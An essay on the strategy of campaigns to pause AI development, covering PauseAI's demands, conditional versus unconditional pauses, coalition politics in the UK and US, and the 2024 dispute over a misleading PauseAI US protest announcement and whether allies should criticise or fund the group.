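A campaign can ask for a full pause in public while lobbying for smaller laws, as PauseAI's British branch does. There is little evidence that demanding a pause helps or harms the smaller demands. Choosing allies is harder. Unions, climate groups and parents could bring far more people than the pause groups have, but many of them care more about jobs, schools or data centres than about a halt to training. In the United States, most of the new allies are on the left, but a law would need votes from both parties.

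### What each demand would do

The demands differ mainly in when training would stop and what would allow it to start again.

| Demand | When training stops | When it can resume | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global pause | When governments agree | When an international agency judges it safe | PauseAI |
| Pause if AI proves dangerous | When a model crosses a set danger threshold | When the developer shows that the danger will not arise | Some participants in a 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum |
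| Pause if rivals pause | When every other major company credibly commits to it | The demand doesn't say | Stop the AI Race |
| Ban | At once | Never | Stop AI |
| Smaller laws on testing, liability or transparency | They don't require a stop | – | PauseAI UK, alongside a global pause |

### Is "pause" an honest slogan?

Holly Elmore has argued since 2023 that "pause" is the best public demand because it is short and hard to distort. Someone who hears only "pause AI" knows roughly what the campaigners want, whereas "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. A slogan about aligning AI needs a long explanation, and someone who misunderstood it might support work that makes AI more powerful. Elmore also wants developers to have to show that AI is safe, instead of critics having to show that it is dangerous. She leaves the details to the legislators and policy specialists who will write the law.

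In autumn 2023, jacobjacob brought together Holly Elmore and Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, to discuss protests in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles had carried a sign that read "Careful Now" outside Meta's San Francisco office, because he wasn't sure what else he could fully endorse that would fit on a sign. He said it felt almost dishonest to shout for a policy when he saw at least a 20% chance that it would make things worse.

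Elmore replied that a slogan can be less specific without being incorrect. "Pause AI" leaves out how long the pause should last and who would enforce it, but it still accurately states what she wants. She also thought listeners would take away a broader message than the policy, that AI is dangerous and that they can support a solution.

Her distinction is a good one, but it has limits, which came up in the same conversation. Miles worried that people would think the slogan covered narrow AI systems that could save lives, and the use of AI as well as its development. Elmore replied that she thought she did mean both development and deployment. PauseAI's own proposal, however, leaves existing tools in use. A slogan can omit the length of a pause without misleading anyone, but omitting which AI would stop is riskier, since some people may oppose a pause only because they think they would lose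 a tool they rely on.

The two of them considered longer versions, including "Pause Frontier AI" and "Pause God-like AI". An extra word would remove much of the ambiguity, but few passers-by know what "frontier" means here. More precise demands can also confuse people. The Meta protesters made a narrower demand, that the company stop publishing its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system). Elmore had thought this was simple and was astonished by how much confusion it caused.

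Miles became convinced that a pause would be better than no pause, but not that campaigning for one would improve the world. Elmore had met a fellow organiser with almost the opposite view, who was unsure whether a pause would be good but more confident that advocating one was. The organiser's position makes sense if the demand mainly shifts politicians towards milder measures. But it also means asking the public to support something he might not want, which is harder to defend as honest than leaving out the details.

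### Should the pause wait for a trigger?

In the 2023 forum debate, the case for a conditional pause began with a principle that most people accept, that nobody should build an AI system that would be very dangerous. A law could define in advance what counts as very dangerous. For example, evaluators might test whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. If the model completed 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability, the developer would have to stop making it more capable until the developer could show that the danger would not arise.

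Supporters of a conditional pause gave several reasons for waiting. Safety researchers could study more powerful models before the halt. Clear evidence of danger would make people more willing to pause, so the pause might last longer. Companies would also resist less, because they wouldn't have to give up anything they were already doing. Supporters conceded that an unconditional pause is easier to explain and harder for companies to game.

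Elmore objected that nobody knows how capable a system can become before it is too late to stop. Winning support for a pause also takes an unknown amount of time, so campaigners can't plan to succeed at exactly the right moment. And if training stopped just short of superintelligence, one company that broke the rules could cause the disaster. These objections are strong against waiting until the last moment, but weaker against a cautious threshold that a model would reach early.

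OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, gives some support to the claim that evidence of danger makes a pause easier. But a trigger for pausing is much less useful if the company that sets it off also decides when to resume, as OpenAI did.

Stop the AI Race demands a pause that depends on whether rivals also pause, rather than on test results. Financial Express reported that Michaël Trazzi justified this condition at the group's July 2026 march by saying that the companies "can't stop the race, unless other people stop". The group still made the same conditional demand on its website in July, although some observers thought the demand had changed since its March protest.

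The message around the demand changed. The July marchers wanted companies to restrict all new model training, according to the same report. In October the group joined Irreplaceable's walkout for an immediate freeze, and KQED photographed one of its organisers speaking at the San Francisco rally. The 2023 case for a conditional pause included a prediction that the public would turn any such demand into an unconditional one, because the condition is too subtle. One small group doesn't prove this, but conditions stated on a website do seem to get dropped at protests.

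### The mildest demand and the strictest

Employees of the AI companies made an even milder request in *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter that asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, which was easy for them because it didn't ask anyone to stop. The request still has some value for pause campaigners, since any international pause would need reliable ways to check that companies were obeying it.

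Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* argues for demanding much more. Its author used to recommend building a "pause button", partly because it seemed impossible to object to, but now favours stopping outright because the companies are trying to build machines that replace all human labour in a world where many rulers are despots. Making such machines obedient would not solve that problem, since they might obey the wrong people.

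Supporters of a pause and supporters of a ban can march together for now, but they would disagree if a company produced convincing proof that its next system was safe. PauseAI would then agree to let training resume, while someone worried about mass unemployment or tyranny would still have reason to oppose it.

### How PauseAI UK combines a pause with smaller laws

PauseAI UK's main demand is still a global pause, but it also presses Parliament for developer liability and better reporting of AI cyberattacks. Stricter liability would give companies a financial reason to hold back a risky system. The group thinks such laws make AI safer directly and also help the group gain influence and credibility with politicians.

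The branch says campaigners often have strong short-term reasons to weaken their demands, and it is glad that having "pause" in its name makes this harder to do. It generally defers to specialists such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the wording of a treaty.

Demanding both a full pause and smaller steps makes sense because they suit different audiences. Few people will march for a new reporting channel, and a member of Parliament can sign an amendment but can't deliver a global pause. Work on smaller laws could take up all of PauseAI UK's time. The group could guard against this by asking whether each law would make a later pause easier, for instance because the government would learn which companies are training the largest models.

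### Does a bold demand make smaller ones look reasonable?

Elmore thinks asking for a pause makes other regulation look moderate. If politicians are debating whether to halt AI development, a licensing system may seem like a compromise. She has seen something similar in the animal welfare movement, where the Humane League campaigned against the meat company Tyson Foods while the Good Food Institute praised Tyson for investing in meat substitutes.

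Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about AI policy, predicts the opposite in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He thinks most people know so little about AI safety that they will judge everyone in the field by its most visible protesters. A politician who has heard only of people demanding a halt might then assume that a careful proposal for safety testing comes from the same people.

The best experimental evidence does not strongly support demanding either a full pause or smaller steps. Simpson and colleagues found that an extreme demand barely changed support for a moderate group, but a short experiment could not show whether years of campaigning change what seems normal.

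The 2025 letter to Google DeepMind is more encouraging for Elmore. About 60 British politicians signed a modest request from an organisation named after its radical demand, so the name evidently didn't deter everyone. But nobody has published how many politicians refused to sign, or how many would have signed the same letter from a group with a less radical name.

A bold demand can also help in bargaining. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban building data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, as described in Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. If the ban became law, companies that wanted to build would have a strong reason to accept the legislation. The tactic can work even if no one finds the ban reasonable, as long as it has enough votes to make the threat believable.

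By September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had gone further and announced legislation to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, according to a press release that Irreplaceable links to. Having sponsors in Congress makes a pause harder to dismiss as a fringe idea, but it doesn't show that milder bills became easier to pass.

### What the new allies want

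Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told marchers in London in February 2026 that people with very different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". PauseAI UK considers the march a success because it brought together people worried about future AI and people worried about AI's present harms, two groups that have often opposed each other. But a musician at the march suggested to Transformer that the law should allow only legitimate uses of AI, which would restrict existing tools that a pause would leave alone.

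American campaigners have built wider coalitions. Public Citizen, a consumer group, supported a People's AI Action Plan for organisations working on labour, climate, immigration and children's safety online. Irreplaceable demands "a say", meaning public control over how AI is used; "a stake", meaning an economy that benefits everyone; and "a slowdown", meaning a halt to systems that pose existential risks (Irreplaceable).

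People who joined for one of these demands may not need the others. The AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of unions, has an agenda for "worker-centered" AI made up of principles to protect workers' rights, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that union leaders appeared with Sanders in April 2026 to demand an equitable introduction of AI with workers in charge. A union that wants its members to gain from new AI could support a pause to win time for negotiations, but it might abandon the campaign once companies offered a good deal.

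The shared demand of Irreplaceable's October 2026 walkout varied from place to place. In Denver an organiser called for a freeze but also for a statewide moratorium and rules on data centres (Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*). Students in Florida concentrated on AI surveillance (WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*). In Boston the president of the state teachers' union asked for "educators, not ed-tech" (Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House*, 2026). A governor could grant the requests about schools and data centres without slowing any frontier company.

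The groups can still agree on a demand when someone drafts it for them. Irreplaceable's education fund, Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI have sued five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asking a California court to stop them from developing and releasing new models. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports that the groups accuse the companies of causing a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public. Heat Initiative's chief executive spoke mostly about harm to children, but she sought the same court order as the other groups.

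The lawsuit could also work faster than Irreplaceable's political programme. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets aside 2027 for building a coalition and 2028 for questioning candidates, with a target of binding rules by 1 January 2030. That date may surprise supporters who signed a demand to "Freeze AI Now", and people who expect superintelligence within two or three years would consider it too late.

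### Which danger should come first?

A coalition has to decide how much to talk about extinction. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests campaigning against concentrated power instead, because people can oppose it for different reasons, and recommends looking for these people in unions, churches and town halls. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also argues for opening with a subject other than extinction, and cites a British poll in which 89% wanted an independent AI regulator with real powers.

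That figure is a reason to talk about regulation first, but people who want a regulator may not want a pause. PauseAI UK tries to connect the two by treating job losses and autonomous weapons as early points on a scale that ends in extinction. Someone who joins because of one danger can learn about the others.

Miles warned Elmore against using many arguments at once. If campaigners make three claims, he said, opponents can answer the weakest one and appear to have won. The weakest may be the claim about data centres' water use, which is greatly exaggerated according to Understanding AI. Elmore was less worried because she doubted that advocacy works like a formal debate. Campaigners can reduce the risk by letting each partner make its own case and asking them all to repeat only the common demand.

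Some potential allies will not want to campaign alongside people who work in AI. In *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (September 2026), the digital-rights group Fight for the Future separated the danger from the executives who were warning about it. A coalition that relied heavily on quotations from chief executives could lose the support of groups like this, which might suspect it of advertising the companies' products.

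### Leicht's argument against building a movement

Leicht's September 2025 essay is the most developed argument against recruiting a mass following. He thinks technical arguments about losing control of AI will never bring out large crowds, so organisers will have to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment and technology companies. Once those people have joined, the organisers can't easily control what the movement asks for.

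He thinks AI makes this worse because the right policy keeps changing. Suppose a movement had formed around a legal limit on training runs above 10^25 calculations, a threshold regulators have used to identify powerful models. Developers later found they could improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, which a limit on training would miss. A small group of experts could drop the old limit within weeks, but thousands of supporters who had campaigned for it might feel betrayed.

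A road safety campaign can move from seat belts to speed limits and still show that it is pursuing the same goal, because deaths can be counted. An AI movement can't measure whether it has reduced the risk of extinction, so Leicht expects it to keep making outdated demands or drift towards whatever its members are angriest about. Politicians could then pass popular but ineffective rules and claim to have given the movement what it wanted.

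Leicht also fears that organised recruitment would discredit existing support. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have blocked state AI laws. He partly credits public opposition that conservatives such as Steve Bannon had voiced, and argues that it worked because senators believed it was genuine. If 5,000 people phone Congress without prompting, politicians may infer that many more voters agree, but if a well-funded group recruited all the callers, they may infer only that the group has money. Critics call such manufactured support astroturfing.

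Leicht prefers separate organisations that represent particular groups, such as young people, artists or workers. His example is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Each organisation could press for a law its members understand, and a mistake by one would do less damage to the others or to AI safety experts.

### How well has his argument held up?

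Events in 2026 support parts of it. The October walkouts drifted towards local concerns much as he predicted, and the accusation of astroturfing came within weeks of Irreplaceable's launch. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reported that the group was offering organisers $2,000 a week and had not named its donors. One of the group's strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit with effective altruist funding. Protos is openly hostile to effective altruism, and unions pay their organisers too. But people are entitled to ask who funds a movement that calls itself "people-powered", and Irreplaceable could answer by naming its donors.

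Leicht's claim that movements can't change their demands looks weaker. PauseAI dropped GPT-4 as its threshold without a visible revolt. Leicht gives Brexit as one example of a movement tied to a single goal, but a reader of his essay pointed out that many Brexit supporters later regrouped around new demands under the same leader. The reader added that movements whose goals keep growing rarely produce good policy, which is Leicht's main concern.

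Other critics rejected the idea of leaving AI policy to experts. One, who makes videos about AI risk, told Leicht that ordinary people had a right to fight for their families' survival, and that politicians would do nothing without them. Leicht replied that he objected to organisations creating a movement as a deliberate strategy, not to people getting involved. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* sides with the critics, arguing that a broader base may be the only way for AI safety advocates to get what they want.

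Earlier evidence on whether to recruit widely is mixed. Pi and colleagues linked broad coalitions to success in disputes over AI, but Wouters and Walgrave found that politicians respond more when demonstrators agree with each other. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* raises the possibility that different groups could meet regularly to find a common aim, but reports that many people doubt they would find one.

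Leicht's advice is most useful now to funders. Unions and opponents of data centres were organising without help from AI safety groups, so a popular movement against AI companies will exist whether or not safety groups join it. If safety groups stay out, they have no say in its demands. They can take part without trying to run the movement, and they can fund narrow groups openly instead of presenting a new organisation as a spontaneous uprising.

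### Could one party come to own the issue?

Elmore once described a nightmare in which Donald Trump says he wants to "Pause AI". His opponents would start to dislike the phrase overnight, and politicians would repeat slogans to their own supporters instead of discussing the danger. She thought AI would become a party issue whatever campaigners did, and that a diverse coalition was the best protection.

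By late 2026 the more likely risk was that pausing AI would become a cause of the American left. Irreplaceable's partners include the Women's March and Schools Drop ICE (ICE is the US immigration enforcement agency). A conservative parent who worries about AI might refuse to join a walkout with them. *The current AI strategic landscape* warns that a contest between left and right would put AI safety "in a lot of trouble", though its author refuses to pretend to be conservative.

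*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* suggests that campaigners take only the political positions their goal requires. Asking for liability laws or treaties strains their relationship with the richest companies, but the goal requires it. Positions on immigration or the Middle East are avoidable, and taking them makes campaigners less credible to people who disagree. By this test, limits on data centres could belong in a pause campaign because they affect how much computing power companies have.

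Some people on the right might help. Understanding AI lists two Republicans among the potential allies, Josh Hawley, a senator concerned about jobs, and Ron DeSantis, Florida's governor at the time. In March 2026, parents, technologists and conservative policy leaders launched a group to demand protection for children and workers (Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026)). The group calls itself "pro-innovation" and doesn't ask for a pause, but it can reach Republican voters who would ignore Irreplaceable.

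Two separate coalitions may therefore achieve more than a single broad one. Conservative and progressive groups could each make their own arguments to their own supporters and support the same bill when it reaches Congress. PauseAI could work with both if it keeps to its single issue, but that will be difficult if most people at its marches come from one side.

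## Should people who share the goal criticise imperfect advocacy?

In November 2024 Michael Dickens, who later reviewed the research on protests, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he planned to give $30,000 to PauseAI US. Mikhail Samin, who also wants to prevent dangerous AI, replied that the group probably did more harm than good. Greg Colbourn, another supporter of a pause, thought criticism like Samin's could be dangerous because so few people were doing this work. Samin has the better case on misleading claims, which supporters should correct even when a friendly group makes them. But many other complaints about pause campaigns concern style or inexperience, which are weaker reasons to withhold support.

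### The argument over a donation

In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, Dickens (2024) reviewed 28 organisations, ranked the AI Safety and Governance Fund first and PauseAI US second, and invited readers to change his mind before he sent the money. Samin runs the AI Safety and Governance Fund, so he had an interest in where readers gave, but he was open about its disappointing grant results and recommended several other organisations.

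Samin wrote that PauseAI was "likely to be net-negative, especially PauseAI US", and gave two examples. The first was that PauseAI's website had at some point implied that bad actors would probably use AI to hack everything, shut down the internet and make society collapse. Samin thought that anyone who knew about computer security would dismiss this, and then dismiss the group's warnings about extinction too. PauseAI Global, the international organisation, edited the claim after he spoke to its leaders. The second example was a protest PauseAI US organised that February, which he called deceptive.

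### The protest over OpenAI and the Pentagon

On 12 February 2024, PauseAI US and a group called No AGI protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Announcing the protest, PauseAI (2024) urged people to tell OpenAI "Stop working with the Pentagon!" It explained that OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy on 10 January, and that TIME had reported a week later that OpenAI would take the Pentagon as a client. The organisers demanded an end to all military work and said nobody could trust a company that revised its "ethical and safety boundaries" for convenience.

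In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore says she first planned a general protest against OpenAI. When the Pentagon story broke, she made it the "small ask", a topical demand that gives journalists a reason to cover the event. The "big ask" was still a pause. While drafting the press release, she began to call OpenAI's usage policy its "charter". The charter is a different document that sets out the company's mission, so the error made the accusation much more serious. She noticed it before the protest, spent hours correcting copies, added a note about the change and told protesters in a group chat.

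Samin (2024), in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, accepted that the word "charter" was an honest mistake but objected to the corrected version. By his account, OpenAI was developing open-source cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. The usage policy applied to customers of OpenAI's public service and still prohibited them from developing weapons. Even under the old policy, OpenAI could have signed a separate contract with the Pentagon. The announcement mentioned none of this, so readers would probably imagine that OpenAI was helping to build weapons.

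The next day, Samin spoke to three participants who were surprised to learn what the work involved. They told him they would gladly have come to a more general protest. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come specifically to oppose military uses of AI. This is a small sample, and a critic of the protest chose whom to ask, but it shows that the announcement misled some of the people it was meant to attract.

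A commenter, Jason, agreed that the wording was significantly misleading and said a newcomer who found out would probably stop listening to the group. He offered no opinion on whether anyone meant to mislead. Elmore replied that she hadn't expected people to assume the work involved weapons and was probably "pretty out of touch with how a naive reader would interpret it".

She still defended the demand, because she thought cybersecurity work was a first step toward deeper military involvement. That could be a good reason to protest. But she could have said openly that OpenAI was starting with cybersecurity and might move on to weapons. The description of the current work would be inaccurate even if the prediction about later work was correct.

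Oliver Habryka, who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, had attended an earlier PauseAI protest but stayed away from this one. He pointed out that a usage policy is a set of rules for customers, so OpenAI had not broken a promise by changing it. He also worried that organisers would count people who came to support a pause as supporters of an unrelated demand about the military.

The press coverage suggests that Elmore was wrong to believe most onlookers would only ever notice the words "Pause AI". PauseAI's press page lists at least four headlines about the protest that mention the Pentagon or military work. Anyone who read only those headlines would have thought the small ask was the main message.

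Samin had privately warned Elmore on 31 January that people might misunderstand the wording. Elmore says she found his objections confusing and thought he mainly wanted more detail than a short announcement could hold. Samin also accused her of threatening him to stop him publishing his criticism and of lying about their conversations. She says she suggested changes to his draft and told him he could post it. Readers can't tell who is right without seeing the private messages. The public record shows that the announcement was misleading, but not that Elmore intended to mislead anyone.

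### Three answers to the same mistake

In December 2024, Colbourn argued that "we absolutely cannot let perfect be the enemy of the good". He believes that superintelligence may arrive soon and will probably kill everyone unless governments act, and that they won't act without pressure from many more people. He thinks supporters should accept that campaigners will sometimes get things wrong, because harsh criticism from allies could drive away the few existing campaigners and discourage others from joining. He added that when the risk is this high, critics need a very strong case to call a group net-negative.

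Elmore's experience partly supports Colbourn's worry about discouragement. She was handling media work almost alone and describes sobbing in a bathroom over Samin's accusations on a night when she should have been celebrating. She kept going, but a volunteer with a full-time job might have quit. However, Colbourn gives no evidence of how often this happens, and volunteers may also leave if they discover that their group misled them.

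Samin replied that he wasn't recommending inaction. He wanted campaigners to act with integrity, and thought the urgency made this more important. Someone who catches a campaigner in one misleading claim may ignore later true ones. This distrust can also spread to other groups that warn about AI, and if superintelligence is close, they may not have time to win back trust. Samin said effective altruists should already have learned this from Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to their causes whom a jury convicted of fraud.

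Samin also warned against lying for the sake of a pause. Colbourn had defended people who make mistakes, not people who lie, so the two were partly arguing about different things. Both could agree that campaigners should never lie and that they will make mistakes. They would still disagree about unintentionally misleading messages, and the protest appears to have sent one.

Dickens treated the protest as evidence about how PauseAI US would behave in future. He agreed that the message was misleading but didn't think the problem was especially serious. A repeated pattern would have worried him more, and deliberate deception would have come close to ruling out a donation. He thought PauseAI US was less competent than an ideal protest group, which would have avoided the mistake, but more competent than most possible protest groups.

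An example with invented numbers shows why repeated mistakes matter more than a single one. Suppose a donor is 70% sure that a group is careful, and that in a typical year 40% of careful groups and 80% of careless ones publish something misleading. If the group publishes something misleading one year, the donor should then be about 54% sure that it is careful, which is a reason to watch it more closely. If it does so again the next year, the donor should be only about 37% sure, which means the group is probably careless.

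The website Samin cites doesn't clearly count as a second mistake, because PauseAI Global and PauseAI US had become separate organisations. But Elmore had been warned about the misleading message before the protest, so it reflects worse on her group than an error nobody had pointed out.

Dickens also didn't expect much from any strategy. He told another commenter that he didn't think pause protests would work and was choosing "whichever bad plan seems the least bad". A donor who thinks like this will tolerate flaws that would put off someone who sees a more promising option.

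### Which flaws should supporters tolerate?

Some flaws only limit how much good a campaign does. An inexperienced lobbyist may get fewer meetings and make a weaker case than a veteran would, but his work is still a gain if the campaign would otherwise have no lobbyist. Colbourn's saying about the perfect and the good applies well to cases like this.

A misleading claim is different because it can do harm. A journalist who feels deceived by one group may distrust the next one that calls, even if that group is honest. The campaign might still do more good than harm, but it would have done better without the claim.

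Whether to criticise also depends on how hard the flaw is to fix. One more sentence in the Pentagon announcement, saying what OpenAI's work involved, would have removed most of the problem. Samin says he would have had no objection if the organisers had returned to their original, general message. They could have avoided misleading people and still held the protest. Habryka sympathised with how hard it is to rethink a protest just before it happens, and that difficulty is a good reason for organisers to check their claims earlier.

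Whether to fund a group is a separate question from whether to criticise it. In 2025 Dickens knew of only two groups organising protests in the United States for a pause, PauseAI US and Stop AI, and he disliked Stop AI's disruptive tactics. A donor who rejected PauseAI US could fund Stop AI, wait for a better protest group to appear, or pay for another kind of work. Samin preferred the last option and recommended organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), so he too was comparing PauseAI US with real alternatives.

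Critics usually compare PauseAI US with a version of itself that has fixed the problem they point out, so someone can fund the group and still criticise it in public. Dickens defended his donation and called the group's message misleading in the same public discussion.

### Should critics speak in public or in private?

Samin got PauseAI Global to change its website by talking privately to its leaders, but his private warning to Elmore in January did not change the announcement. Once the press release had gone out, a private conversation could not correct what journalists and protesters had already read.

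Elmore conceded much more clearly to Jason's public comment than to Samin's post, although both made the same central point. Samin had accused people of deception. Jason explained how a newcomer would read the text and didn't guess at anyone's motives, and Elmore thanked him for that. One exchange is weak evidence, but critics lose nothing by describing an error without claiming to know why someone made it.

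Samin also wanted effective altruists to create "mechanisms" to prevent misleading messages. Elmore replied that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and did not need the movement's approval. She was right to refuse, because many people in that movement don't support protests at all and could have used a power of approval to block them. A commenter called JWS also objected that communities enforce their norms through argument, not through central review of every press release.

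Dickens faced a similar complaint about his own review, because he published it without letting the 28 organisations check it first. He had written that MIRI was aiming at the general public and not at policymakers, and he added a correction after a MIRI staff member pointed out that it did both. He explained that contacting everyone would have taken a long time, and that talking to people beforehand might have made him too polite to publish harsh but true judgements.

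Another commenter, Abby Babby, replied that many people who read the first version would never see the correction. She added that some policy groups can't answer criticism in public without revealing confidential work. Larks, who used to publish similar reviews, had found a method that took less work. He sent each organisation a draft of its own section, allowed a few days for comments and then decided for himself whether to change anything.

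Larks's method seems best for a long review, because it catches factual errors and still lets the critic be harsh. *Thoughts on my donation process*, an essay by a donor, argues that most people are too nice, and hurt others in the long run by withholding useful information. But if a group is about to send a false claim to reporters, a few days' notice is too long, and a critic should contact the organisers at once and speak publicly if they don't correct it.

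### Do supporters hold protesters to a stricter standard than researchers?

Technical research on AI safety can backfire too. Safety researchers at OpenAI helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people rate highly. Dickens doubted that the method reduces existential risk. Colbourn argued that it had enabled OpenAI to release its models to the public, gain a huge number of users and become very profitable. If he is right, this research did far more to speed up AI than any clumsy protest could, though companies might have found another way to make chatbots useful.

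Dickens (2025) treats research and advocacy more evenly than many critics do. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, he writes that MIRI's early warnings about AI seem to have helped motivate Sam Altman to start OpenAI. He doesn't blame MIRI for this, because he thinks nobody could have predicted it. By the same standard, supporters should blame protesters for harms the protesters could have foreseen, but not for every harm that follows from a protest.

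Public messages still deserve particularly careful checking, because few people outside the field read a weak research paper, while a protest may be the first thing a newcomer hears about the danger of AI. That is a good reason to expect protesters to be accurate, as researchers must be, but not to make them prove that a march can't backfire when nobody asks the same of research that makes AI more useful.

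### Complaints about style

Two days after Samin's comment, Eevee asked the same forum for objections to the group in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (2024). Marcus Abramovitch called its protests "juvenile" and complained that protesters had called Altman and Dario Amodei evil. When readers asked for evidence, he linked to a video, but another commenter noticed that nobody in it said "evil". Abramovitch said he might have misremembered. The protesters had chanted that several companies "suck" and that Amodei and Demis Hassabis were "reckless".

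Abramovitch maintained that he was right in substance, but the difference matters because calling an executive reckless is a criticism of his conduct, which the protesters believe and can argue for. Ben West, another commenter, thought the chant was tame for a protest. The chant does have a drawback, because campaigners may later need Hassabis to promise a conditional pause. Still, it honestly expresses the protesters' view, so its rudeness is a smaller problem than a polite announcement that misleads readers.

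Another critic who shares PauseAI's goal objects to activism itself. The critic concedes that PauseAI doesn't block roads, damage art or lie about its opponents, but says it copies the look of movements that do and will inherit their bad reputation. A British PauseAI protester replied that people in Britain see large marches almost every week and usually judge them by their aims. He said the group deliberately borrows from Extinction Rebellion so that people immediately recognise a protest.

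The critic admitted that the claim was only an impression. Gethin and Pons provide better evidence, and it supports the protester. They found that peaceful protests rarely provoke a backlash, although they studied much larger movements.

In the thread that Eevee started, Matrice Jacobine called PauseAI's approach a "cargo cult", meaning that it copied the outward form of the climate movement without what made that movement work. Jacobine argued that climate activists could point to a scientific consensus, whereas protesting about AI in 2024 was like holding an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-nineteenth century. Colbourn thought a closer match was the late 1980s, when the climate scientist James Hansen warned the US Senate about global warming. Elmore added that people help create a consensus by acting as if the issue matters.

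Jacobine's comparison goes too far, since by 2024 many leading AI researchers had already warned that AI could cause human extinction. But it is a useful reminder to protesters not to present a disputed forecast as settled science.

### Why do some supporters stay silent?

Elmore thinks many effective altruists avoid supporting PauseAI because they fear losing status or their connections with AI companies. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI agreed that money, status and pressure from colleagues discourage people from talking about the danger, including people who think these things don't influence them.

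Another commenter thought that most effective altruists simply didn't support a pause, and cited the researcher Carl Shulman, who had said he would rather spend political effort on other measures than on an early pause. Elmore replied that Shulman had told her he meant only a pause by one party acting alone. Nobody in the discussion offered a poll, so we can't tell from it how much of the silence came from fear and how much from disagreement.

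The blogger Scott Alexander gave a third reason in his comment on Dickens's post. He feared that protests would make AI companies less willing to listen to people who worry about safety. Executives may one day have to decide how much computing power to devote to making AI safe, and he wanted them to see safety as something respectable people care about. He leaned towards supporting campaigns that achieve the most for the goodwill they lose. Dickens answered that this depends on several strong assumptions, including that making AI safe will be fairly easy and that executives can be persuaded.

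### Who gave money, and who declined?

Elmore (2024), in *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, wrote that PauseAI US had only enough money to operate until the end of 2024. It had received several quick "speculation grants" from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports many AI safety groups, but nothing in the fund's main round.

| Funder or adviser | Decision on PauseAI US | Reason, and who gave it |
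|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | Several speculation grants, then nothing in the main round | Elmore gives no reason and says the result caught her off guard |
| Open Philanthropy | Will not fund it, according to Elmore | "Political reasons", according to Elmore |
| Samin, 2024 | Advised others not to donate | Misleading messages and the risk of backfiring |
| Dickens, 2024 | Planned to give $30,000 | Few others fund protests |
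| Dickens, 2025 | Planned to give $40,000 | Few others organise protests or letters to Congress |

Elmore made the claim in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* about Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that has funded many AI policy groups. The phrase "political reasons" could mean that the foundation disliked protests, thought a pause was bad policy or feared damage to its other work. Elmore was also raising money at the time, which gave her a reason to stress that PauseAI US had no large funders.

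A refusal from the Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't reflect a careful assessment of a group either. Zvi, who has advised the fund on its grants, warns in *The Big Nonprofits Post* that advisers have little time and rely heavily on rules of thumb. Samin reported that one of the fund's advisers worried that Samin's project might swamp effective altruism with "normies", ordinary people unfamiliar with its ideas. That fits Dickens's impression that institutional funders are wary of public campaigns.

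Dickens saw this wariness as an opportunity. He thought there was a 60% chance that lobbying groups would do more good than protest groups if their budgets were similar. But protest groups had so little money that he expected an extra dollar to do more good there. He estimated that MIRI had more than 100 times as much money as PauseAI.

Funders may also avoid a group because it is bad, so a small budget alone doesn't make it a good choice. Neel Nanda raised a version of this problem when he objected to Dickens's rule of thumb against donating to organisations that Open Philanthropy supports. Nanda argued that even if a funder has poor judgement, doing the opposite of what it does isn't good judgement.

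By November 2025, Dickens was more confident that peaceful protests help, because he had since reviewed the research on them. But pause protests had not yet gained much momentum, which he took as weak evidence against them. He thought most of their expected value came from a small chance that they would grow very large, perhaps after a frightening incident.

Dickens had also come to think that letters to Congress might be the most important thing PauseAI US did. He believed that nobody else was running letter campaigns on specific AI bills. In May 2025 the group organised letters against a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation. The Senate later voted against blocking state AI laws by such a large margin that one group's letters are unlikely to have decided the result, though they may have helped build the wider opposition.

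### What would a donation need to achieve?

In 2024 Dickens built a rough model to compare donations to AI policy with donations to technical research. The model assumes that a donation to research makes the difference only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of what it takes to make AI safe. Dickens's best guess was that making AI safe would cost about $100 billion and that people would spend only about $1 billion, but he was very unsure of both figures.

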